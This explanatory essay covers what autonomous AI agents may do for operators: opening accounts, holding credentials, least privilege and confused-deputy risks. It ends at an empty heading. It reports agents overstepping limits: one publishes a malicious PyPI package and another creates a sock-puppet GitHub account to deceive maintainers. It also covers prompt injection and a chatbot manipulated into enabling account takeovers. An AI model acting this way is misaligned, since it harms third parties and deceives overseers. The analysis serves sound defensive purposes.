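# What autonomous AI agents may do for their operators, and what they must tell them

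## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for an operator?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools, over many steps, towards a goal that somebody gave it. A chatbot answering a question only produces text, but an agent can send an email, change a file or rent a server, and the effects remain whether or not anyone reads the conversation that led to them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists an agent's components as a language model, tools, credentials and an objective. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key or an access token (a pass that a service issues for stated rights, usually for a limited time).

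The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent, gives it its goal and is responsible for what it does. Operators use agents so that they can do other work, so the agent takes many steps that nobody individually approved. Some of those steps involve outside parties. The agent may register with a company, log in somewhere with the operator's password, or put a page on the public web, and the operator may find out late or never.

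### How an agent works

The model only writes text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how this works. The software first gives the model a list of tools, with a note on what each does and how to address it. The model writes a message to one of them, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model writes a message with a flag that ends its turn.

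An agent that works "until the goal is met" stops when the model's output indicates that the goal has been met, unless a time limit, a spending limit or a person stops it earlier. The model can also process only a limited length of conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts were removed. These could include a restriction that someone typed on the first day of a month-long task.

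Parkinson and colleagues describe two ways an agent can get access. Either a person delegates their own rights and the agent acts on that person's behalf, or the agent has its own identity and rights. In both cases, somebody fixes the agent's access when issuing it, and the part of the system that picks the next action (typically the language model) receives no information about it. The model can therefore pick a tool that uses far more access than the step needs.

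### Operators, users, developers and third parties

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. A user is someone who talks to an agent that another party runs, such as a customer using a shop's support chat. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as the website it registers with, the bank that processes its payment, or the volunteer who maintains the software it changes.

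Laboratories define these roles differently. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses "operators" for the companies and individuals that reach Claude through its programming interface, usually to build a product. OpenAI calls the same customers developers. If a researcher pays for a commercial agent app and tells it to put her data online, both laboratories would call her a user, and the firm that made the app would be an operator to Anthropic and a developer to OpenAI. But in the wider sense of the word she is the agent's operator, because she started it and chose its goal. One person can also hold several roles, as when a programmer builds an app and is its only customer. OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through the programming interface has no way to detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

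Both companies also rank the sources of instructions. Anthropic calls itself, operators and users Claude's "principals", meaning that Claude should give weight to their instructions and act on their behalf. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it is not bound by their instructions. It should treat a command in a web page, email or search result only as information about what that source contains. OpenAI likewise gives tool outputs no authority.

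In Anthropic's scheme, a Claude agent that directs several copies of itself acts as their operator or user, and treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), argues that delegating to another agent involves more than dividing up a job, since it also passes on authority and responsibility and raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper warns that in long chains, each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule, so a small misreading at the top can pass through many agents before anything stops it.

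### A broad goal and what it leaves open

Suppose a research group wants the public to be able to download a dataset for 30 days. The group could give its agent a list of steps: upload this file to our web server, at this address, under this text; try the link on the page each morning; email us if it fails; delete the page on day 31. Or it could give the agent a broad goal, which specifies a result and leaves the steps to the agent: "Keep a public download page for this dataset running for 30 days."

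The second version fixes a result and a duration. It leaves the agent to settle at least the following:

- where the page lives (the group's own server, a free hosting service, a rented machine);
- who registers with the host, under what name and email address;
- whether the agent may accept the host's terms of service, or enter a payment card to start a free trial;
- which version of the files goes up, and whether anyone looks through them for personal data beforehand;
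- what the page tells visitors about the dataset's makers, its licence and whom to contact;
- how much to spend if downloads outrun the free allowance;
- what keeps the page alive while the agent is not running, for instance a scheduled program that needs a credential of its own;
- what to do if the host suspends the page: appeal, wait, move elsewhere, or register again under another address;
- what becomes of the page, the account, the scheduled program and the stored password on day 31.

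A competent human assistant would settle most of these alone and ask about two or three. The list of steps has risks too. If the server fails on a Saturday, the agent with the list emails people who are away, and the page stays down until Monday. Tomašev and colleagues treat the coarseness of an objective and the degree of autonomy as separate settings, so the group could give the one-line goal and still require the agent to check with them before registering anywhere.

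Laboratories expect their models to cope with incomplete instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model in an agentic setting should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the world. It should favour reversible steps, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI presents this partly as a target and does not claim that its models already behave this way throughout. Its example of a misreading is an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to seek clarification where the ambiguity is genuine. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the model with the hard part of deciding which of the nine items above are genuinely ambiguous.

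### Able, authorised, wanted

People can easily confuse what an agent can do, what its operator has authorised and what its operator would want if asked, because in a well-run task all three are the same.

Parkinson and colleagues call an agent's ability its effective authority, meaning every operation on every resource that it can cause the surrounding systems to perform at a given moment, whether directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. This authority can be much wider than anyone intended. For example, a group might give the agent a server login so that it can upload one file, but on many servers that login also lets it delete everyone else's files.

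An operator's authorisation is narrower. It sets the scope of a task, meaning the actions, systems, amounts and times that the operator has allowed. In classical computer security, authorisation is almost the same as ability, because a sound system refuses access that nobody granted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information. With an agent, part of the authorisation is written in plain English. "Use only our own server" restricts the agent's scope, but no machine enforces it until someone turns it into an access rule. Until then, the agent can overreach, meaning act outside its scope, without breaking into anything.

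Anthropic separates an operator's immediate request from the purpose behind it and from background standards the operator might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For the download page, the request might be for a working link, the purpose might be to let other researchers use the data, and a background standard might be that the file contains nobody's home address.

The download page can pull all of these apart:

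| What the agent does | Able? | Authorised? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a colleague's project from the server to free space | Yes, the login covers the whole server | No | No |
| Buys the largest plan on a hosting account that the group handed over with no spending limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves the page to an outside host overnight after the server fails, although the group had said "only our own server" | Yes | No | Quite possibly |
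| Corrects the dataset's entry in the university catalogue, as the group asked | No, it has no login there | Yes | Yes |

The overnight move was overreach, even if the group is pleased with it on Monday morning. It is an awkward case because the group wanted the page up and would probably have said yes. But that is the agent's own prediction, which nobody can test beforehand except by asking, whereas an engineer can inspect what the agent is able to do and anyone can read the instruction. The outside host is even less able to judge what the group would have said, since it sees only a registration and knows nothing of the group's wishes.

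### Why accounts, credentials and publishing need special limits

An account remains after the agent stops, unlike much of what an agent does, such as reading a web page, running a calculation or drafting a paragraph and throwing it away. The account that the agent opened for the download page is still there on day 31, perhaps with a payment card on file. Its new password lets the agent do things that no one at the research group ever gave it the means to do. To get the account, the agent also had to accept a contract in the group's name, or in a name it made up.

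An agent's credentials matter mostly because they determine what it can access. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. To summarise the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code), the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user has connected it with an older, broad type of access token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and it can use them in every repository the user can open. Withdrawing the token stops further access, but whatever the agent has already read stays in its working context and can appear in a later message. When an agent uses a person's delegated rights, its actions may also look like that person's own to the service.

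A public page is easy to delete, but if two hundred people have already downloaded a file with personal data from it, they will still have their copies. Readers will treat text published under the group's name as a statement from the group. If the page lists a contact address and the agent reads the mail sent there, strangers can also put text in front of the agent.

Other actions can do more damage at once. Tomašev and colleagues say that irreversible steps such as making financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders call for stricter control than writing a draft, and a deleted database is surely worse than a stray hosting account. But an operator is likely to notice a lost database, and the loss is largely the operator's own. A forgotten account or an unwanted page can go unnoticed by the operator for months, and it may bother someone who never agreed to deal with an agent.

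### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set down the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit damage, since an accident or error can affect only what the program can access. Investigators also have fewer programs to check when someone has misused a privilege. The military "need to know" rule is the same idea. Practice falls well short of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used 1% of their permissions. The principle is harder to apply to agents because someone has to know what the job requires. An assistant that needs two reading tools in the morning may have to repair broken code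 in the afternoon, and when the goal is broad, nobody can list the needs in advance. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination, which is one reason researchers have proposed more formal permission models for agents.

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program holds, but a program can also go wrong by using its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party. The standard account is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in its own home directory, so that it could keep usage statistics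 there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the bills.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company added the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to pass the compiler a "capability" instead of a bare file name. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file couldn't supply one.

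An agent with a mailbox and a server login is in much the same position as the compiler, except that the compiler accepted only a file name from strangers, while the agent accepts any text. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported case on GitHub in which a stranger's malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into using its user's access to read private repositories and publish them. The rule that text from tools carries no authority is meant to prevent this, and the software labels each message with its source. But whether the model treats the text accordingly depends on its training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the specification that contains the rule.

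## When may an agent open an account?

Least privilege is harder to apply to an account that the agent opens itself, because the limits the operator set at the start may not cover that account, and the operator may not even know it exists.

### What an account gives an agent

An account on GitHub has a name that appears next to everything the agent posts, so other people can reply to it and recognise it later. It also comes with storage, so a later run of the same agent, or a different agent, can read the files and notes left there. Because the account outlasts the task, its password still works after the operator has revoked every credential they issued for the task.

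An account also makes an agent easier to believe. The maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes go into it, sees a user name, a profile and perhaps some earlier work. Most people will assume that a person is behind them, and that two accounts belong to two people.

Having one account often helps an agent open another. Many websites ask for an email address, and some email providers ask for a phone number. Websites impose these requirements partly to slow automated sign-ups. PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software, requires a verified email address before anyone can register a project or upload a file. PyPI's *Common questions* lists hindering automated mass sign-ups as one reason.

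Most agents will need accounts for routine reasons. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, points out that before a coding agent can put an application online, it needs an account with a host, a way to pay and an access token. Putting the research group's download page anywhere other than the group's own server would require at least an account.

### The account on PyPI

In a test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI and published a malicious package there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and fetch a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the model had been told in its instructions that it was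 in a simulation without internet access.

To register, the model had to give PyPI an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, and it failed to get the money to buy one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

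Anthropic found the case only by searching old transcripts, and has since changed its view of the cause. In July it judged the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had kept writing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. Even then, it thought the lengths the model went to fell short of good conduct. In September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the model had acted recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what it wrote.

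The revision rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points within the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

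Few operators will ask an agent to attack anything. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it. But the sign-up itself involved no hacking, and an agent looking for somewhere to host a dataset could meet the same request for a phone number. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised along the way that the registry was real. The model treated each refusal as another obstacle to its goal, and nobody had told it which systems were in scope.

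### Invented people on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a worse case a few days before Anthropic's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, its staff ran hacking exercises 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet.

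Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 overreached in nine of its 43 AISI runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates need careful interpretation because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that quotes AISI's technical paper at length, reproduces a diagram of what followed. The agent wrote to both maintainers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it from its first account, then used a second account to pose as another person who had read the code and found nothing wrong. According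 to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before the second post so that the two would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

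One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. AISI was assessing the agents independently, but the leftover accounts connected them. AISI's staff later reviewed all 122 runs, first with automated scans and then by hand, to work out what the agents had done. GitHub helped them remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created.

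AISI acknowledges that its own choices made much of this possible. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not tell the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but some agents overreached even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of the test.

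Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. That seems right, since AISI had asked for attacks and left real targets within reach. It explains less about the second account. Nobody told the agent to create a false witness, and it did so because a single account was no longer convincing. The case is good evidence that a capable agent can think of this by itself, but it is of little use for estimating how often one would do so in an office.

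### A dating profile

The third case occurred during ordinary use, not in a test or through hacking. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Jack Luo, a computer science student in California who set up an agent with OpenClaw. People download this program, connect it to a language model and instruct it through a messaging app. Luo's agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that he had not directed the agent to do this and the profile did not show who he really was.

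However, Luo had told the agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, "and other platforms". That wording arguably authorised it to join a dating site for agents, but the agent still produced something Luo did not expect and would not have written himself. The story also depends on Luo's own account, since AFP does not describe any record of what the agent did.

AFP found a second profile on the site that used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and used no dating apps. An academic consulted by AFP thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account on X, so this may well be ordinary human impersonation. Still, the person shown in a profile may not be the agent's operator and may never have heard of the site.

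### What the sites allow

GitHub and PyPI both forbid agents from registering accounts. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, require a human to create each account and prohibit accounts registered by "bots" or other automated methods. GitHub allows a "machine account", which a person sets up for automated work. That person accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and is responsible for the account's actions. Several people may direct it. Each person may have one free machine account as well as one free personal account.

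PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025) copy most of this wording from GitHub but are stricter about machine accounts. PyPI may still permit machine accounts created before it built features for the same purpose, such as upload tokens, which let a program publish through a person's existing account. A new agent on PyPI should therefore use a token instead of its own account.

So the accounts in both security incidents would have broken the rules even if the agents had used them to publish something useful. PyPI reserves the right to suspend anyone's access at any time, with or without notice, and even a well-meaning operator would have little basis for complaint if it suspended a forbidden account after an agent had used it for a month's work.

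Other services invite agents to sign up. MoltMatch is intended for them, and Cloudflare now has a sign-up procedure for agents. An agent with a broad goal will encounter both kinds of site, often within the same task, and a general permission to "register where necessary" does not distinguish between them.

### Four rules for new accounts

Operators can choose among at least four rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
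|---|---|---|
| No new accounts | Invented identities, surprise profiles, leftovers | The agent fails at any task that needs a new service |
| Only accounts the operator has made | Accounts the operator has never heard of; breaches of human-only sign-up rules | A person's time for each account, and some foresight about which ones the task needs |
| Accounts opened after approval and listed in a register | Unwanted accounts, and accounts that everyone forgets | Waiting for an answer, and the work of keeping the register accurate |
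| Free creation under a visible agent label | Agents passing for people | A growing number of accounts that nobody supervises, and conflict with many sites' terms |

A ban on new accounts suits the many tasks that don't require an account, such as sorting files or summarising papers. Properly enforced, it would have prevented all three cases, but like any limit that exists only in the instructions, it is hard to enforce. AISI is now building finer network controls into its exercises, and an operator could likewise restrict an agent to a list of named sites. This would keep it away from the sign-up pages of unknown hosting companies, but not from those of sites it needs for other reasons. An agent that may read GitHub, for example, can usually also reach GitHub's registration form. Not giving the agent a mailbox helps in such cases, provided that it cannot get one elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did.

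A ban has the same drawback as the research group's list of steps. If the server fails, the page stays down over the weekend.

Under the second rule, the operator makes the accounts and the agent only uses them. This fits GitHub's machine accounts exactly. It also means that a person sees the sign-up page and will notice things an agent might not think worth mentioning. Luo would presumably have noticed that he was joining a dating site. The rule would also have prevented the false reviewer on GitHub, because AISI would have had to create the second persona itself. It would not have stopped the agent from proposing malicious code through a legitimate account, because it only controls who the agent appears to be.

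An operator who gives an agent a broad goal cannot know in advance every account it will need. The operator might set up a hosting account and then find that the agent also needs one with a service that monitors whether pages are online. The agent can ask for that account and wait, but someone then has to spend ten minutes filling in a form, which is the sort of work the operator had hoped to avoid.

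Under approval with a register, the agent proposes an account, a person agrees, and the agent or its software completes the sign-up, so the operator does not have to fill in the form. The request has to state the service, the name and email address on the account, the likely cost and the date on which the account should close. A request such as "May I register with a hosting provider?" is too vague for the person to make a sensible decision. These details are then kept in a register that the agent cannot edit. It is safer if the sign-up software writes each entry, because a register that relies on the agent's reports will miss any account the agent does not report.

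Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe launched something close to this in April 2026. The user logs in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. The agent can then buy a web address and put an application online. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms. If Stripe has no payment method on file, the agent asks for one, but the agent never sees the card number. The account belongs to an identified person from the start, which is a clear improvement on opening one with a disposable email address.

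The announcement is Cloudflare's description of its own new product, and it leaves gaps. Cloudflare says that people "can be" involved in granting permission, and that no human step is required beyond accepting the terms. A user might therefore approve one project and get several services they never considered individually. The announcement also doesn't mention a closing date for any account or service. The rule as a whole doesn't help on GitHub, which requires a human to create the account even if the operator has given the agent permission.

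Free creation under a label, the opposite approach, lets an agent register wherever a site permits it, as long as the account openly states that an agent runs it. If both GitHub accounts in the AISI incident had carried a label naming the same operator, the second could hardly have passed as an independent reviewer. A label that said only "I am an AI agent" would have been less effective, since a maintainer might still have counted two agents as two opinions. The label also has to be hard to leave off, because an agent willing to invent a colleague would also be willing to omit a line from a profile. Websites would therefore need some proof of who runs the agent.

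Labeling an account as agent-run doesn't help the operator, though. Everyone on MoltMatch already knew that agents ran the profiles, and Luo was still surprised. This rule also leaves the most forgotten accounts of the four, because no person decides to open the account and so no person has a reason to remember it.

For most operators, the sensible default is to create the accounts themselves and to allow sign-up on approval only at services that have a procedure for it. A label is useful with either arrangement but doesn't replace it. Under any of the rules, an agent should never have two accounts on the same service that appear to belong to different people. Hardly any honest task seems to need this, except a test on the operator's own site.

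### Who owns the account, pays for it and closes it

GitHub's and PyPI's definitions of a user include any person or organisation that directs the use of an account. So an operator is probably the user of an account that its agent opened, even if nobody in the organisation has seen the sign-up page. Both sites hold the user responsible for all content and activity under the account. PyPI also makes the user responsible for any fees.

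Spending limits only partly control the bill. Stripe caps an agent's spending at $100 a month by default, but the cap applies to each provider separately, so an agent that signs up with six of them could spend $600 a month. A cap also doesn't cancel subscriptions, so a forgotten hosting plan at $8 a month can keep charging for years without reaching the limit.

Closing an account can be harder than opening it. PyPI cannot cancel an account in response to an email or phone call, so the owner has to log in and cancel it from the settings page. If the agent chose the password and registered with a throwaway address, the operator may be responsible for an account they cannot close. The simplest precaution is to require the agent to register with an email address the operator controls, so that the operator can reset the password.

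Before closing an account, the group should copy anything it wants to keep, end paid plans, revoke access tokens and stop any scheduled programs. PyPI, for example, permanently deletes the contents of an account's projects as soon as the owner closes the account. The group should close the mailbox last, because password resets and final bills arrive there. An agent can do most of this work, but a person should check the result against the register, since an agent that runs out of time or money may stop before cleaning up.

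Another approach is to make accounts close automatically. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) reports on accounts that let an agent put a program online without registration. The account and everything the agent has put there expire after 60 minutes unless a person claims them. Willison (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, had a model build and deploy a small web tool this way and found that the process worked as advertised. An account that the operator forgets about therefore disappears unless someone else knows it exists and claims it.

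An hour is still long enough to do damage, since the package on PyPI was online for about that long. It also gives the group very little time to act. If the agent moved the download page to a temporary account on Saturday night, someone in the group would have to claim the account within an hour, or the page would be gone by Sunday.

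## How should an agent hold and use credentials?

If someone in the research group claims the temporary account in time, the group still has to decide how the agent will access it afterward. Suppose the agent only has to upload new versions of the dataset for 30 days, but the account also contains two older projects, the billing settings and a button that deletes everything. The group could give the agent the password. It could have the hosting company issue an access token that only allows uploads to one project, or add the agent to the account as a separate member with its own login. It could also use a broker, a separate program that keeps the credential and uploads the data to the host when the agent requests it.

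The agent may make mistakes, and an outsider may hijack it by planting instructions in a web page or email it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

| Arrangement | What a mistaken or hijacked agent could do | How the operator withdraws access | Can the host's log tell the agent from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Anything the group can do, including locking the group out | Change the password and end open sessions | No |
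| Access token with stated rights | Anything within those rights | Disconnect the agent's software at the host | Partly: it shows which software acted |
| Identity of its own | Anything its own rights allow, possibly for the wrong person | Disable that identity | Yes |
| Broker | Anything the broker's rules allow, without ever seeing the secret | Change the broker's rules | Only if the broker passes on the agent's name |

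### Giving the agent the password

*Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how quickly it has become common for people to give agents their personal and work passwords. So many people do this probably because it requires no cooperation from the hosting company.

The host treats anyone who enters the group's password as the group. An agent that misreads "remove the old version" could delete an older project, and a hijacked agent could change the password and the recovery address. To withdraw the agent's access, the group has to change the password, which also interrupts every colleague who uses it. The group should also end any open sessions and delete any access keys the agent created, since these may keep working after the change.

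The host's log records only that the group logged in. An unfamiliar network address might suggest that the agent deleted the project, but wouldn't prove it. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can plausibly deny an action the record attributes to them. NIST names payments and health records as areas that need it most.

A mailbox password is more sensitive than most because it can open other accounts. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, points out in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that many accounts rely on email for password resets. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism is simple. Anyone who can read the group's mail can ask the hosting company for a reset and open the link, so permission only to read mail can, in effect, be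 permission to change things elsewhere.

People can also share their access with an agent without typing a password. If a researcher runs an agent on her laptop under her own user account, it can usually open her files and use any keys stored there. NIST recommends running such agents in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the machine) or within software that restricts their actions.

An agent might also ask for a password halfway through a job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets the software ask the user for more information. This is useful for questions such as "Which version should I upload?", but it could also be used to ask for a password. According to NIST, the protocol includes a specific warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

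### An access token with stated rights

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without giving it the password. For the download page, it would typically work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the hosting company's own login page, with a list of the rights it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
2. The user logs in there, reads the list and agrees. Only the hosting company receives the password.
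3. The host sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each request, and the host checks that the token is valid and covers the action.

If the agent's token only allows uploads to one project, the agent can't access the billing settings or delete the older projects. It can still upload the wrong file, and a hijacked agent could replace the dataset with a corrupted copy, because the token allows uploads.

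The operator is also limited to the rights that the service offers. If the host has one scope for reading and another for everything else, an agent that needs to upload files gets every other right in the second scope too. NIST warns that moving to modern protocols doesn't by itself solve overly broad access. It mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software ask for more specific rights. If the host supports the extension, the group's agent could request permission to upload files of up to two gigabytes to one folder.

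Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy can use them. The same is true of API keys, the long strings that many services issue for programs to use. These keys often give broad access and may remain valid for years. NIST says that people often leave both tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The agent's software signs its requests with a private cryptographic key, and the service accepts the token only with a signature from that key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. DPoP doesn't help when an outsider hijacks the agent, because the agent's software will sign the harmful requests too.

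Expiry limits the damage from a stolen access token. If the token lasts an hour, the thief has at most an hour to use it. But the dataset job lasts 30 days, so the agent's software will usually also get a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. Thieves will then want the refresh token instead. The group should at least make the refresh token expire on day 31, so that access ends even if everyone forgets about the agent.

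The user can withdraw access earlier, without changing any password, by removing the agent's software from the host's list of connected applications. An access token may still work for a few more minutes or hours, because some services check only its signature and expiry date.

Users of Instinct, a personal assistant that connects to email, calendars and other applications, reported that it kept and summarised their emails after they revoked its access, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* describes one user who received a summary of his emails a few hours after disconnecting the assistant from his Google account. The assistant told him it had stored the messages unencrypted for later searches. An assistant's account of its own storage is weak evidence, but the company's terms also allowed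 it to keep using data it had already indexed. An operator who wants the data deleted therefore has to request that as well as revoking access.

With an OAuth token, the host can log which application acted for the group, because it issued the token to that application. A shared password would identify only the group. But if five agents run in the same application, they may all appear under one name. If members of the group also use that application by hand, the log may not distinguish their actions from an agent's.

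### Giving the agent its own identity

The group could instead add the agent to the hosting account as "dataset-uploader", with its own credential and permission to change one project. NIST favours this approach and wants each agent to have a unique identifier and its own rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

An agent with its own identity doesn't need a permanent password. NIST suggests SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Software such as SPIRE can check a program before giving it an identity document. The program then presents that document to other services, which can verify who issued it. If the documents expire quickly and the software renews them automatically, there is no long-lived key for someone to leave in a file.

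Many companies want something similar. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to another NIST consultation, on the security of agents. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation were among those calling for agents to have unique credentials, limited authority, and access that operators can revoke at machine speed. Some of these firms would sell the necessary products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, giving "dataset-uploader" its own credentials lets the group switch it off without affecting anyone else, and the host's log records which changes it made.

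Somebody has to switch off the agent's credentials when the project ends. NIST warns that agents may find and use orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody looks after them. The group could use SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and removing identities across several systems, to remove the agent's identity on the project's end date.

A separate identity can also make the confused deputy problem worse, because the agent may have rights that the person talking to it lacks. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how this happened to Meta's support assistant in May 2026. The attackers appeared to connect from the victim's region, started a password reset, and then asked the assistant to change the account's email address. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the attackers' address, then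 a password reset link. They took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, among others.

Ordinary users couldn't change these settings without logging in, but the assistant could do it for them. A log that correctly named the assistant would have helped investigators afterwards but wouldn't have prevented the takeovers. The Decoder argues that the system should have required confirmation through the original email address or a device the owner had already verified. This check would run outside the language model, so an attacker couldn't prompt the model to skip it. Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on the evening the wave of high-profile takeovers began.

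### Keeping the secret in a broker

With a broker, the agent never receives the host's credential. It sends the broker a request such as "upload version 3 to the survey project". The broker checks the request against its rules, then adds the credential and sends the request to the host, or has another program do so. It removes anything secret from the result before returning it to the agent. Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe works similarly for card payments.

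Project Navi, in a response to NIST, proposes a version for agents that write software. The design treats the agent as untrusted and runs it in its own container, a closed-off environment for a program. The broker runs in a second container, and a third holds the "runner", which has the privileges to carry out approved actions. The broker leases rights to the agent instead of granting them permanently, and a person can approve requests after receiving an explanation.

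A hijacked agent can't leak a secret it has never seen, but it can ask the broker to do anything the rules permit. If the only rule is "allow requests to the hosting company", the agent can still delete the older projects. The group would need to list the project and the actions the broker may allow. It would also need to block other routes to the hosting company, such as a browser with a saved password.

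To withdraw access, the group only has to change a rule, and the host's password can stay the same. The broker can also keep a detailed log of which agent asked for what. But if it uses the group's ordinary credential, the host will still record the group as the author of every upload. The broker is also an attractive target, since one successful attack on it could expose the secrets for every service the agent uses.

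A broker is well placed to check individual actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that software should decide whether to allow each tool call an agent makes. A broad credential issued at the start can't account for later events, such as an agent reading a malicious email on day 12 and then requesting something unrelated to its task.

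Surapani and colleagues identify two main unsolved problems, which are enforcement at the time of action and limiting what an agent can put together from many permitted actions. As an example of the second, a broker might correctly allow an agent to look up one customer's address, then allow a thousand more lookups until the agent has copied the customer list.

For the download page, the best choice is probably to give the agent its own identity with permission for only that project, if the host offers this. An OAuth token is a reasonable alternative. A broker is worth the extra work when the only available credential is much too powerful, or when the agent reads a lot of text from strangers. The group should give the agent the password only if the account contains nothing else of value, and even then the password should be one the group uses nowhere else.

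### Passing limited authority to another agent

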